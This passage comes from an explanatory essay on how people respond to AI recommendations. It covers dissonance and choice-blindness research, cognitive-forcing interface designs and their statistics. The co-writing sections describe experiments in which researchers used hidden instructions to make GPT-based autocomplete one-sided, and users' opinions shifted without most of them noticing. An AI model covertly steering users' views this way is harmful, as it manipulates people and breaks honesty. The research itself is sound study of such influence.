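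In most laboratories, students read that their university was considering a large tuition increase. One group wrote arguments in favour of it after the experimenter reminded them that this was voluntary and asked whether they were willing. Another group was simply told to write them. The remaining students, also reminded that they could refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into. Everyone then rated the increase from 1 to 9, as most had already done in a survey at least a week earlier.

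| | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since the survey | Uncomfortable (1–5) | Conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded of choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, instructed | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Wrote on other topics, reminded of choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

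The effect of choice did not replicate. Students who were reminded that they could refuse ended up with no more favourable attitudes than students who were instructed. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), while an earlier meta-analysis had put the average effect of this procedure at 0.81. The reminder did make students feel considerably freer, so the lack of an effect wasn't due to a failed reminder.

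Arguing for the fee increase did raise students' support for it, by 0.26 standard deviations compared with students who wrote about something else. Those who argued for it also reported more discomfort and more conflict. But the shift was small in absolute terms. They were still firmly against higher fees, and about half of their one-point change since the survey also appeared in the comparison group.

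This fits versions of the theory that emphasise inconsistency, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that students who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for a tuition increase may find some of them convincing. The comparison group didn't think of such reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effects of inconsistency and self-persuasion.

Vaidis and colleagues argue that the reported discomfort contradicts Bem's explanation, in which discomfort plays no part. That conclusion seems premature, because writing against one's own view may be unpleasant and may also change one's attitude without the discomfort causing the change. Their own analysis gives some reason to suspect this. If discomfort had produced the change, the gap of 0.46 points between the voluntary essay writers and the comparison group should have shrunk when discomfort was held constant. Instead it grew to 0.51 points,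 and to 0.63 when feelings of conflict were held constant. Among the voluntary essay writers, those who felt worse were *less* favourable to the increase.

This is hard to interpret, though, because students rated their feelings after rating the policy. Those who had already changed their minds might have felt relieved and remembered less discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues also point out that they didn't design the study to examine the role of feelings.

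Critics have focused on how much choice the students felt they had. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones objected that the instructed students rated their freedom at 4.44, close to the middle of the scale. If these students felt fairly free, they may have experienced dissonance too, which would explain why the two essay groups had similar results. Sleegers and colleagues reply that nine earlier studies had even higher ratings in their low-choice groups, yet researchers interpreted them as support for the theory.

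Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that students who argued for the policy moved towards it only if they reported high freedom of choice, as the original theory predicts. But students weren't assigned to feel free or pressured, so strong opposition to higher fees could explain both why some felt pressured and why they didn't change their minds. Sleegers and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that dissonance theory doesn't explain why the relationship was reversed among students who wrote on other topics.

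The objection about the middle of the scale has some merit, and one failed procedure doesn't refute a theory with other evidence behind it. But the older evidence from this procedure is weak. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier induced-compliance experiments, most with fewer than 25 people per condition and none preregistered. With groups that small, only large differences reach statistical significance, so the published effects tend to be exaggerated.

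The students whose opinions shifted in the replication had composed arguments, whereas a user who accepts an AI recommendation usually just clicks. The replication therefore gives little reason to expect that clicking "reject" will make the reviewer think worse of the application. Her situation is more like the students' if she also has to write the rejection letter. The same is true of people in studies that measure opinions after participants write with an AI's help.

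### Why accepting something seems to make people like it more

Another large group of dissonance experiments concerns free choices between similar options. Typically, a participant ranks 15 household objects, chooses between those she ranked seventh and ninth, and then ranks all 15 again. Participants tend to move the chosen object up and the rejected one down. Jack Brehm, a student of Festinger's, took this as a sign that they were justifying their choice to themselves.

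In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same pattern can arise when nobody changes their mind. This happens because people's rankings are partly random, and their choice gives more information about what they preferred all along.

Suppose that half of a population prefers a toaster to a hairdryer and half prefers the hairdryer. Nobody's preference changes, but each time someone ranks the two or chooses between them, there is a 20 per cent chance that their answer is the opposite of their true preference. Of 100 people who ranked the toaster higher, on average 80 truly prefer it and 20 prefer the hairdryer.

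If these people simply rank the objects again, 68 will put the toaster first (80 per cent of the 80, plus 20 per cent of the 20).

Now another 100 such people choose an object to take home before they rank again. By the same arithmetic, 68 choose the toaster, of whom 64 truly prefer it and 4 don't. About 52 of the 68 then put it first in the second ranking (80 per cent of 64, plus 20 per cent of 4). That makes 76 per cent, compared with 68 per cent in the group that made no choice.

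Choosing the toaster seemed to make people like it more only because the choice filtered out most of those who had never preferred it. Selinger and Tapp explain that Brehm's original analysis made this kind of comparison, between an entire control group and only those participants whose choice had matched their first ranking.

Chen and Risen's solution was a control group that ranked the objects twice and chose afterwards. In the example, if the researcher again looks only at people who chose the toaster, 76 per cent of them had put it first in the second ranking, before they chose. If choosing has a real effect, the figure for people who choose before the second ranking should differ from that. When Chen and Risen ran the experiment with real participants, those who chose before the second ranking shifted only slightly more than those who chose after it, which is weak support for dissonance.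 Selinger and Tapp propose instead giving every participant the same pair of objects, whatever their ranking. If nobody changes their mind, the shifts towards and away from the chosen object should then cancel out on average.

Induced-compliance experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides who writes which essay. Studies of AI advice usually don't, because the user decides whether to accept the advice. Suppose reviewers rate an application, see the tool's recommendation to reject it, decide, and then rate the application again. Many of those who followed the tool will have first rated the application higher than their true opinion of it, so their second ratings would fall even if neither the tool nor the decision had affected them.

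The private belief rating proposed earlier for detecting compliance has the same weakness. A researcher could correct for it by having half of the reviewers give their second rating after seeing the recommendation but before deciding, then comparing only the reviewers in each half who followed the tool. If ratings are lower among those who had already decided, the decision probably changed their opinion.

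### Conflict that turns people against the AI

*Partner or Rival?* (Ansari and Ghasemaghaei, 2026) applies dissonance theory directly to disagreement with an AI. Its experiment with 432 employees varied how much the employee's judgement conflicted with the AI's recommendation (low or high), whether the AI's goals were cooperative or competitive, and whether the decision was critical.

More conflict led to more dissonance. Employees with more dissonance also had lower epistemic and social motivation (roughly, less willingness to think the matter through and less concern for a joint result) and more aversion to the AI. Conflict raised dissonance more when employees saw the AI as a competitor and when the decision was critical. In non-critical decisions, whether they saw the AI as a partner or a competitor made little difference.

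This is the opposite of what one might expect from a theory often used to explain why people come round to what they have done. The difference is probably timing. Before the reviewer decides, she has two conflicting thoughts: that the application is good, and that a supposedly competent tool rated it as bad. She can easily remove the conflict by concluding that the tool is no good, which leaves her opinion of the application intact. Once she has rejected the application and sent the letter, that conclusion makes things worse, because it means she turned someone down on the basis of a bad tool's output, so changing her mind about the application becomes more attractive.

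Dissonance by itself doesn't predict whether people will adopt a suggestion they disagree with. Liel and Zalmanson's crowd-workers, who reported discomfort about disagreeing with the AI, tended to follow it more. Ansari and Ghasemaghaei's employees felt the conflict and turned against the AI. Both reactions reduce an inconsistency, so predicting which one will occur requires a further assumption about which is easier. People can presumably reject a competitive AI easily in an important decision, but not a tool that their workplace treats as an authority.

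The employee experiment compared high with low conflict, which is a reasonable test of whether conflict raises the dissonance that people report. It gives weaker evidence that dissonance then causes aversion, because that claim rests on a mediation analysis, and the experimenters measured dissonance by self-report rather than assigning it. Employees irritated by the AI may report both high dissonance and high aversion, even if neither causes the other. Aversion may also come first, since people who already dislike AI may find its disagreement more upsetting.

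Dissonance and aversion to an AI could also rise together because an employee's confidence in her own answer causes both. If she is confident, she has reason to think that an AI that contradicts her is probably wrong. The more confident she is, the more the conflict will bother her and the less she will want to use the AI. Her aversion would be sensible if she really is more accurate than the AI. Even strong aversion doesn't show that she would reject a particular recommendation, especially if her supervisor is watching.

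Experimenters could use Zanna and Cooper's idea to test the link more directly. They could give every employee the same conflicting recommendation and tell half of them that, say, the lighting in the room makes many people tense. If discomfort causes the aversion, employees who blame the lighting should be less averse to the AI. If they are just as averse, the aversion more likely comes from what they think of the AI's answer.

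## How writing with biased suggestions changes the writer's opinions

The employees who turned against the AI could see that its recommendation contradicted them. The conflict is much harder to see when an AI's opinion comes as a suggested ending to the user's own sentence. Suppose the foundation gives its reviewer a writing tool with autocomplete. She starts her assessment of line 23 with "The budget", the tool offers "gives little detail for the second year", and she accepts because it's true. If the tool mostly suggests weaknesses, she may end up with a page of them and a lower opinion of the application, even though she believes every sentence she wrote.

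### The original experiment on social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether writing with biased suggestions changes people's opinions on a public question. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested a continuation in grey whenever they paused. They could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

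The researchers biased the assistant by adding a hidden instruction to the participant's text to explain why social media is good or, for another group, why it is bad. At first the model still followed writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Judges then rated 86 per cent of the full sentences it suggested as supporting the intended side.

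Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a later survey, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The effects on opinion were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

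Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions before the writing task, because they didn't want them to feel committed to those opinions. Random assignment shows that the assistants changed the average answer, but not which participants changed their minds or whether those participants had held a view beforehand. At the end, the researchers asked participants what they had believed at the start, but the assistants affected those answers too.

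### Five more topics and a baseline

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended the design in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people.

In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated topics to hide its purpose.

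People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. The scale ran from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved one step, or that one in eight moved from one end of the scale to the other.

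The second experiment recorded the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks before they each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When someone began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view," the assistant might add that it should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The opinions of participants with the assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group's didn't shift. So the suggestions also affected people who had already stated an opinion and had no obvious reason to pretend to agree with an autocomplete tool in a survey.

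Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of the participants with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and that most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them. Asking whether suggestions are reasonable and balanced is a poor test of awareness, because someone can find a suggestion reasonable and still notice that it is one-sided. Jakesch and colleagues had asked much the same question. In their experiment, only 30 per cent of the people whose views the assistant contradicted noticed an imbalance, compared with 10 per cent of those whose views it supported.

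### Warnings before and explanations afterwards

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias in the AI's suggestions before they wrote, and explained it to others straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in participants' opinions. The researchers had expected the warning to work, because people in the first experiment had mostly failed to recognise the bias and similar warnings have helped against misinformation.

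Warnings may still have a small effect. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that neither measure "made any dent", but also that telling people about the bias "didn't reliably reduce" its influence, which is compatible with a small benefit. If the researchers divided participants evenly between four groups, and individual shifts had a standard deviation of about one point, the margin of error for comparing two groups would be about 0.17 points. The study could then easily have missed a warning that reduced a half-point shift by a third, or about 0.17 points.

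The wording of the warning may also matter. Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which many users have probably learned to ignore. But in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, describes telling people outright that the AI would be biased.

Even after a clear warning, it is hard for a writer to correct for the bias. The reviewer may know that her tool favours criticism, but each criticism may be fair, and she can't tell from the warning which strengths the tool left out. To correct her opinion afterwards, she would need to know how much it had changed, and most participants didn't think theirs had changed at all. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to the suggestions, while people are writing.

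### Whether people have to accept the text

About 30 per cent of participants accepted none of the suggested words, but Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Science News and Scientific American report much the same. If these reports are right, reading a suggestion is enough to change someone's opinion.

The three reports all describe the same study, so they aren't independent evidence, and the lead researcher's wording is ambiguous. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". This could mean that the participants who accepted nothing shifted when the researchers analysed them separately, or that the average shifted across everyone with the assistant, including those who accepted nothing. The paper's abstract doesn't mention the finding.

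The group's average shift in opinion doesn't show whether everyone moved or only some people did. The average would be 0.45 points if everyone moved by 0.45, but also if 30 per cent didn't move and the other 70 per cent moved by 0.64 (0.7 × 0.64 ≈ 0.45).

Analysing the people who accepted no suggestions separately would be more informative but harder to interpret, because participants chose whether to accept any. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably include many who disagreed. Comparing them with the whole control group would therefore understate any shift in their views, and finding a shift anyway would be fairly strong evidence. It would be better still to use the baseline from the second experiment to compare them with people in the control group who disagreed just as much. For now, the claim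 is plausible but less certain than the coverage makes it seem.

### How writers decide what to accept

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues examined what people do with suggestions while they write. They had 19 people in the United States and Britain write about social media with a biased GPT-3 assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session on screen. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

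Most interviewees accepted a suggestion mainly because they broadly agreed with it. Some accepted whatever didn't contradict them, and one said the suggestions "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". Bhat and colleagues don't report how many people did this, and 19 interviews are too few to show how common it is among writers in general. Participants also accepted text because it was well written, or because checking a sentence took less effort than composing one. One participant read the suggestions in full until about the fourth sentence, then began to trust the assistant and accepted suggestions without reading to the end.

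Writers can easily accept a one-sided suggestion because it seems true or because they can remove it later. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of criticisms about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong!" Another noticed moving away from a neutral stance, but felt fine about it because they could always take a sentence back.

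People also had less time to think for themselves. The assistant supplied 31 per cent of the text on average, but participants who used it finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner than those who wrote alone. Suggestions were on the screen for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session.

### Four explanations of the shift

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. They do make some explanations more likely than others.

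The simplest explanation is that the AI's arguments were persuasive. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that reading a list of those arguments influenced people less than using the assistant did. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the abstract, concludes that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain the effect. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect remains to be explained. People can skim a list, whereas autocomplete presents one point at a time, fitted to the sentence they are writing, so the same arguments may persuade more because people actually read them.

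Another reason Jakesch and colleagues doubted that their assistant worked by persuasion is that it affected what people wrote from the first sentence onwards, rather than gradually. But a good argument in the first suggestion could have had the same result.

Cognitive dissonance seems the least likely of the four possible causes to account for much of the shift in opinion. It depends on the writer noticing a conflict, and Bhat and colleagues' interviewees generally tried to reject sentences they disagreed with, so most of them would have had little to reconcile, and anyone who accepted nothing even less. The explanation afterwards should also have reduced the shift, because it gave people an excuse for what they had written, as the $20 did in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. These arguments aren't conclusive, because a writer who doesn't know the tool is biased can still feel uneasy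 about a sentence she accepted, and she may adjust her opinion before she receives the explanation.

Self-perception, in which people infer their opinions from their own behaviour, fits the interviews better. Bhat and colleagues found that writers felt in full control because they could reject or edit anything, so they had reason to regard the finished text as their own view. This could apply even to people who accepted no suggestions, if the suggestions changed what they typed. But participants who learn after writing that the tool was biased should treat their essays as weaker evidence of their opinions, and telling them about the bias made no detectable difference to the shift in opinion.

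The suggestions may instead have changed what writers thought about. According to the logs, seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or contact with friends, multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97. It multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in text participants had typed themselves by 1.65. If 20 per cent of people would otherwise have covered a topic, the share would rise to about 50 per cent for the whole essay and 29 per cent for self-typed text.

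Part of this association probably arises because the model continues what the writer has begun, so someone who starts with addiction gets suggestions about addiction. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, and people with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did. The suggestions therefore affected what the essays were about, although this comparison includes suggested text that people accepted.

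An effect on attention would explain why warnings didn't help, since a warning doesn't supply the points the writer hasn't considered. It would also explain why opinions shifted among people who accepted no suggestions. However, Bhat and colleagues tracked the topics people wrote about and didn't test whether those who wrote more about harms came to think worse of social media. Thinking about a point can also lead people away from the AI's position, as with two interviewees who took up points from the suggestions to argue against them.

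An experimenter could test this explanation by having all participants list points on both sides just before the survey. If the shift depends on what is on people's minds, this should shrink the difference between those who wrote with the assistant and those who wrote alone. Naaman seems to take the possibility seriously in his own work, since he told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

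### Whether writers knowingly adopt views they reject

Writers seem rarely to adopt suggestions against their own judgement. People in these studies generally checked a suggestion against their views and accepted it if it fit. But a writer may find each sentence acceptable even when the whole essay is more negative than her own opinion. By the time she answers the survey, her opinion has often moved some way towards the essay's position, which looks more like private acceptance than compliance.

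Some of the faster writers in Jakesch and colleagues' study may have left in sentences that they would have disowned if asked. The assistant wrote more than 75 per cent of the post for about one in ten participants. On a scale from −1 to 1, the opinions in posts finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for posts that took four to six minutes. The interviews could understate how often people leave in sentences they disagree with, if people underreport it as Asch's students did.

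The reviewer's finished assessment conflicts with what she thought of the application that morning, but an interface can show her this only if her first rating was recorded. A tool that checked each sentence with her would find few conflicts, because she agrees with nearly all of the sentences.

### Defending a choice one did not make

People sometimes give reasons for a position they never took, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the first experiment on this, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs, handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. Participants objected in only 13 per cent of such cases.

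Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did something similar with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had come off it, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden from monitoring e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that the state should be allowed to do so. The experimenters asked participants to read these answers aloud and explain them.

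Participants noticed 44.4 per cent of the reversals when the statements were general principles and 50.0 per cent when they concerned current issues, counting those they mentioned only afterwards. Of the participants, 69 per cent missed at least one of their two reversals, and people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked. Where they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, they still missed 31.4 per cent of the reversals. If people can argue against their own answers within minutes, good arguments in an AI-assisted essay are weak evidence that the writer held the view before she started.

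But some people who seem blind to a switch have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computerised experiments in which 64 people chose between photographs and sometimes saw the wrong one presented as their choice. The researchers estimate that participants had noticed 65.5 per cent of the swaps they didn't report, based on which ones they could pick out afterwards. Of the ten people in the first experiment who reported nothing at the time, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the wrong picture, which is much closer to compliance than to blindness. But the estimate depends heavily on the material. Participants later identified 83 per cent of the unreported swaps with colour photographs, but only 29 per cent with faces, where they also made more false identifications.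 The estimate also may not carry over to Hall and colleagues' paper trick.

The analogy with AI writing tools is also limited because participants in these experiments believe, or have at least been told, that they are looking at their own answer. A writer using autocomplete sees the grey text, knows that a machine wrote it and can decline it. Her situation becomes more like theirs when a colleague asks her a month later to defend her assessment of line 23, because by then she may not remember which of the criticisms were hers.

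## Asking for the user's judgement before showing the AI's

A reviewer who can't remember which criticisms were hers would find it easier to tell if she had rated the application before opening the writing tool. Rating first might also help the colleague who follows the screening tool without reading the file, because he has no judgement for the tool's recommendation to conflict with. If the software asks for his rating before showing its recommendation, he has to read enough of the application to give one.

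Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, describes how asking for the user's judgement first might work. The user has to interpret the problem herself before seeing the AI's interpretation, and she then has her own answer to compare with the recommendation. But Yan also warns that someone who has stated an answer may feel committed to it and reject advice that would have corrected her. This commitment helped Deutsch and Gerard's students because the majority was wrong, but it could make decisions worse with a tool that is usually right.

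People hold on to answers they feel sure of. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between 27 participants and an AI. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. The association held after adjusting for whether the participant and the AI were right, so it wasn't just that confident people had better answers. Everyone had stated a first answer, so the analysis can't show whether stating it made them more stubborn.

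### Three designs that make people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on the obvious diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice, using interface steps that make users think before they can accept a suggestion. They suspected that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is any good.

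In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten options, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another ten or so. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in them.

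Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. The three cognitive forcing designs worked as follows:

- Participants answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

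| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: picked the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: whole answer right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI wrong: whole answer matched the AI's | – | 30% | 26% |
| All questions: picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: whole answer right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

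Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points for the choice of ingredient and by four points for the whole answer, though the smaller reduction could easily be chance. When the suggestion was wrong, people still did much worse with forcing than without any AI. Their accuracy on the ingredient was 49% without AI and 8% when they saw the wrong suggestion immediately, and forcing raised it from that 8% by 19 points.

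Forcing also did not raise accuracy over all questions. If people did better when the AI was wrong but no better overall, they must have done worse when it was right. The AI's suggestions were correct on three quarters of the questions. For those questions, the figures in the table imply that participants picked the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately, and about 67 per cent of the time with forcing. This is a rough calculation from adjusted averages, but it suggests that forcing made people somewhat less willing to follow the AI in general.

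The results are also weak evidence about answering first in particular. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs and found no significant differences between them. The experiment had about 660 decisions with wrong suggestions across five AI designs, or roughly 130 per design, which is too few to rank the designs reliably. The benefit could have come mostly from the waiting or the button, though later papers sometimes cite the experiment as evidence for answering first.

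### Who dislikes it and who benefits

Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system again, but neither difference was reliable. The evidence for a trade-off between liking and performance comes mainly from correlations. People who did well when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. This may be because being forced to think annoyed them, but people who spot the AI's mistakes also have a good reason to trust it less.

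Buçinca and colleagues then split participants by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in this trait. Among the others, the share rose only from 3 to 6 per cent, which wasn't a statistically significant increase. The researchers warn that forcing may therefore widen the gap between people who already do well and people who don't.

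That warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. An increase that is significant in one group and not in the other doesn't establish that the two increases differ. Here the gap between them is about six points, with a margin of error of roughly eight. On the choice of ingredient, the two groups gained almost equally (21 and 17 points). The high scorers, who seemed to gain most from the extra steps, were also the only group that reliably trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

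### A larger experiment with the opposite result

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested the separate effect of answering first. The study recruited 300 people online, and 298 completed it. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and used grades, family background and tuition payments to judge whether each of 15 second-year students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also predicted each outcome, and four of its predictions were wrong. About half the participants saw each prediction immediately, while the others answered first and could revise their answer after seeing it. Some participants in each group also saw an explanation.

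The abstract reports "no evidence" that answering first reduces over-reliance, but in the results, people who answered first agreed with the wrong predictions significantly more often, with odds about 1.6 times as high. For example, if 50 per cent of people agreed with a wrong prediction when they saw it immediately, about 61 per cent would agree after answering first. Explanations made no detectable difference to this effect.

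Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view afterwards, rather than more attached to the answer they had given. They didn't test this.

Low statistical power can't explain the absence of the expected benefit. Nearly 1,200 decisions involved wrong predictions, and about half of those came from people who answered first, compared with roughly 130 for that design in the meal experiment. But every participant saw the same four wrong predictions. The analysis allowed some cases to be harder than others, but assumed that answering first had the same effect on every case. One or two unusual cases among the four students could therefore have produced much of the increase, and a repeat with other cases might not show it.

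The measure of over-reliance also matters, because both experiments' counts include mistakes that people would have made alone. When the only options are "graduate" and "drop out", a participant who makes her own mistake always matches the AI's wrong answer, whereas with ten ingredients to choose from, she may well choose a different wrong answer.

Such matches were probably common. In the group that answered first, 67 per cent of first answers were right, and people switched in 34.7 per cent of disagreements. If both rates also applied to the four cases with wrong predictions, 33 per cent of answers would have matched the AI's mistake before anyone saw it, and another 23 per cent (0.67 × 0.347) would have matched it after a switch. More than half of the measured over-reliance would then have come from people's own mistakes. People who saw the prediction immediately must also have made mistakes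 of their own, so this doesn't explain the increase, but it does make the measure a poor guide to how often people gave in to the AI.

### Whether the type of task explains the difference

Yan's experiment, published in September 2026, found a clear benefit on a task with more possible answers. The participants were 240 trainee teachers at one Chinese university, 148 of whom contributed to the main comparison. They read classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. Yan drafted the recommendations with GPT-4, then edited them so that half matched an expert panel's answer and half contained a plausible error. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading advice was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement.

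With misleading advice, trainees who answered first copied both parts of the recommendation 25.8 per cent of the time, compared with 46.8 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. They also chose the experts' answer more often (53.5 against 37.3 per cent). With good advice, the two groups were right about equally often (65.2 and 66.2 per cent), so there was little sign that trainees clung to their first answers. But Yan points out that the experiment couldn't establish that the groups were equivalent. The confidence interval includes a loss of about 12 points from answering first when the advice was good.

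Doctors classifying heart sounds showed no such benefit. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment from 2023 and 2024 with 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from a simulated AI that was supposedly 96 per cent accurate. In fact, it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

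Half of the physicians classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer. On the last ten recordings, their final answers were right 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. But over the experiment, the final answers of those who classified first became less accurate while their initial answers did not, which means they were giving up correct judgements they had just recorded.

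The physicians' confidence in their own first answers also fell, and faster than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had got worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the system. A physician who believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time can sensibly take repeated disagreements as a sign of her own mistakes.

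Answering first may therefore help most when people have to construct an answer, as the trainee teachers did, and least when they choose between yes and no. The three experiments that isolated the effect of answering first fit this pattern, but they also differed in their participants, in how much people knew about the AI's accuracy, and in how persuasive the wrong advice was. Other evidence is mixed. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with an AI less often. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

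### Showing advice only on request or after a disagreement

Some designs also restrict when the AI's answer appears. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested two of them in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, using a real face-recognition model, FaceNet. Participants recruited online in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The model was right on 92.5 per cent of the pairs.

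In one experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the model's answer on half of the pairs, and saw it automatically on the other half. Given the choice, they asked for it only 26.5 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way, but this average concealed two opposite changes. For a typical participant and pair, the published statistical model implies these rates of correct decisions:

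| | Advice shown automatically | Advice on request |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| AI wrong | 70% | 77% |

The gain when the model was wrong was ten times the loss when it was right, although the gain wasn't statistically significant. But the model was right about twelve times as often as it was wrong, so the two roughly cancel out. Making advice optional protected people from the AI's mistakes mostly by keeping them from seeing its answers. When they asked for advice, they tended to follow it, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

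In another experiment, 86 people judged some pairs alone first, saw the model's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their decision. Kokje and colleagues report that over-reliance fell to 0.9 per cent of all decisions, from 2.12 per cent when the answer appeared automatically. They conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance, but that people also reject more correct advice.

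Their figures for this design suggest something different. It is easiest to see with 1,000 decisions, of which the AI gets 925 right and 75 wrong:

| First answer | Decisions | What people did next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, AI right | 98 | Switched to the right answer in 58, kept the wrong one in 40 |
| Right, AI wrong | 56 | Kept the right answer in 47, switched to the wrong one in 9 |
| Wrong, AI also wrong | 19 | Saw no advice, so the mistake stood |
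| Right, AI also right | 827 | Saw no advice |

The 9 harmful switches are the 0.9 per cent that Kokje and colleagues count as over-reliance. They leave out the 19 shared mistakes because the AI's answer never appeared. But they did count such mistakes when the AI's answer was shown automatically, since nobody knew what people would have answered alone. If shared mistakes are included in both conditions, people agreed with the AI's errors in 21 of 1,000 decisions when advice appeared automatically, and in 28 when it appeared only after a disagreement. Kokje and colleagues acknowledge this larger total, and found that people in the second condition were significantly less accurate on pairs the AI got wrong.

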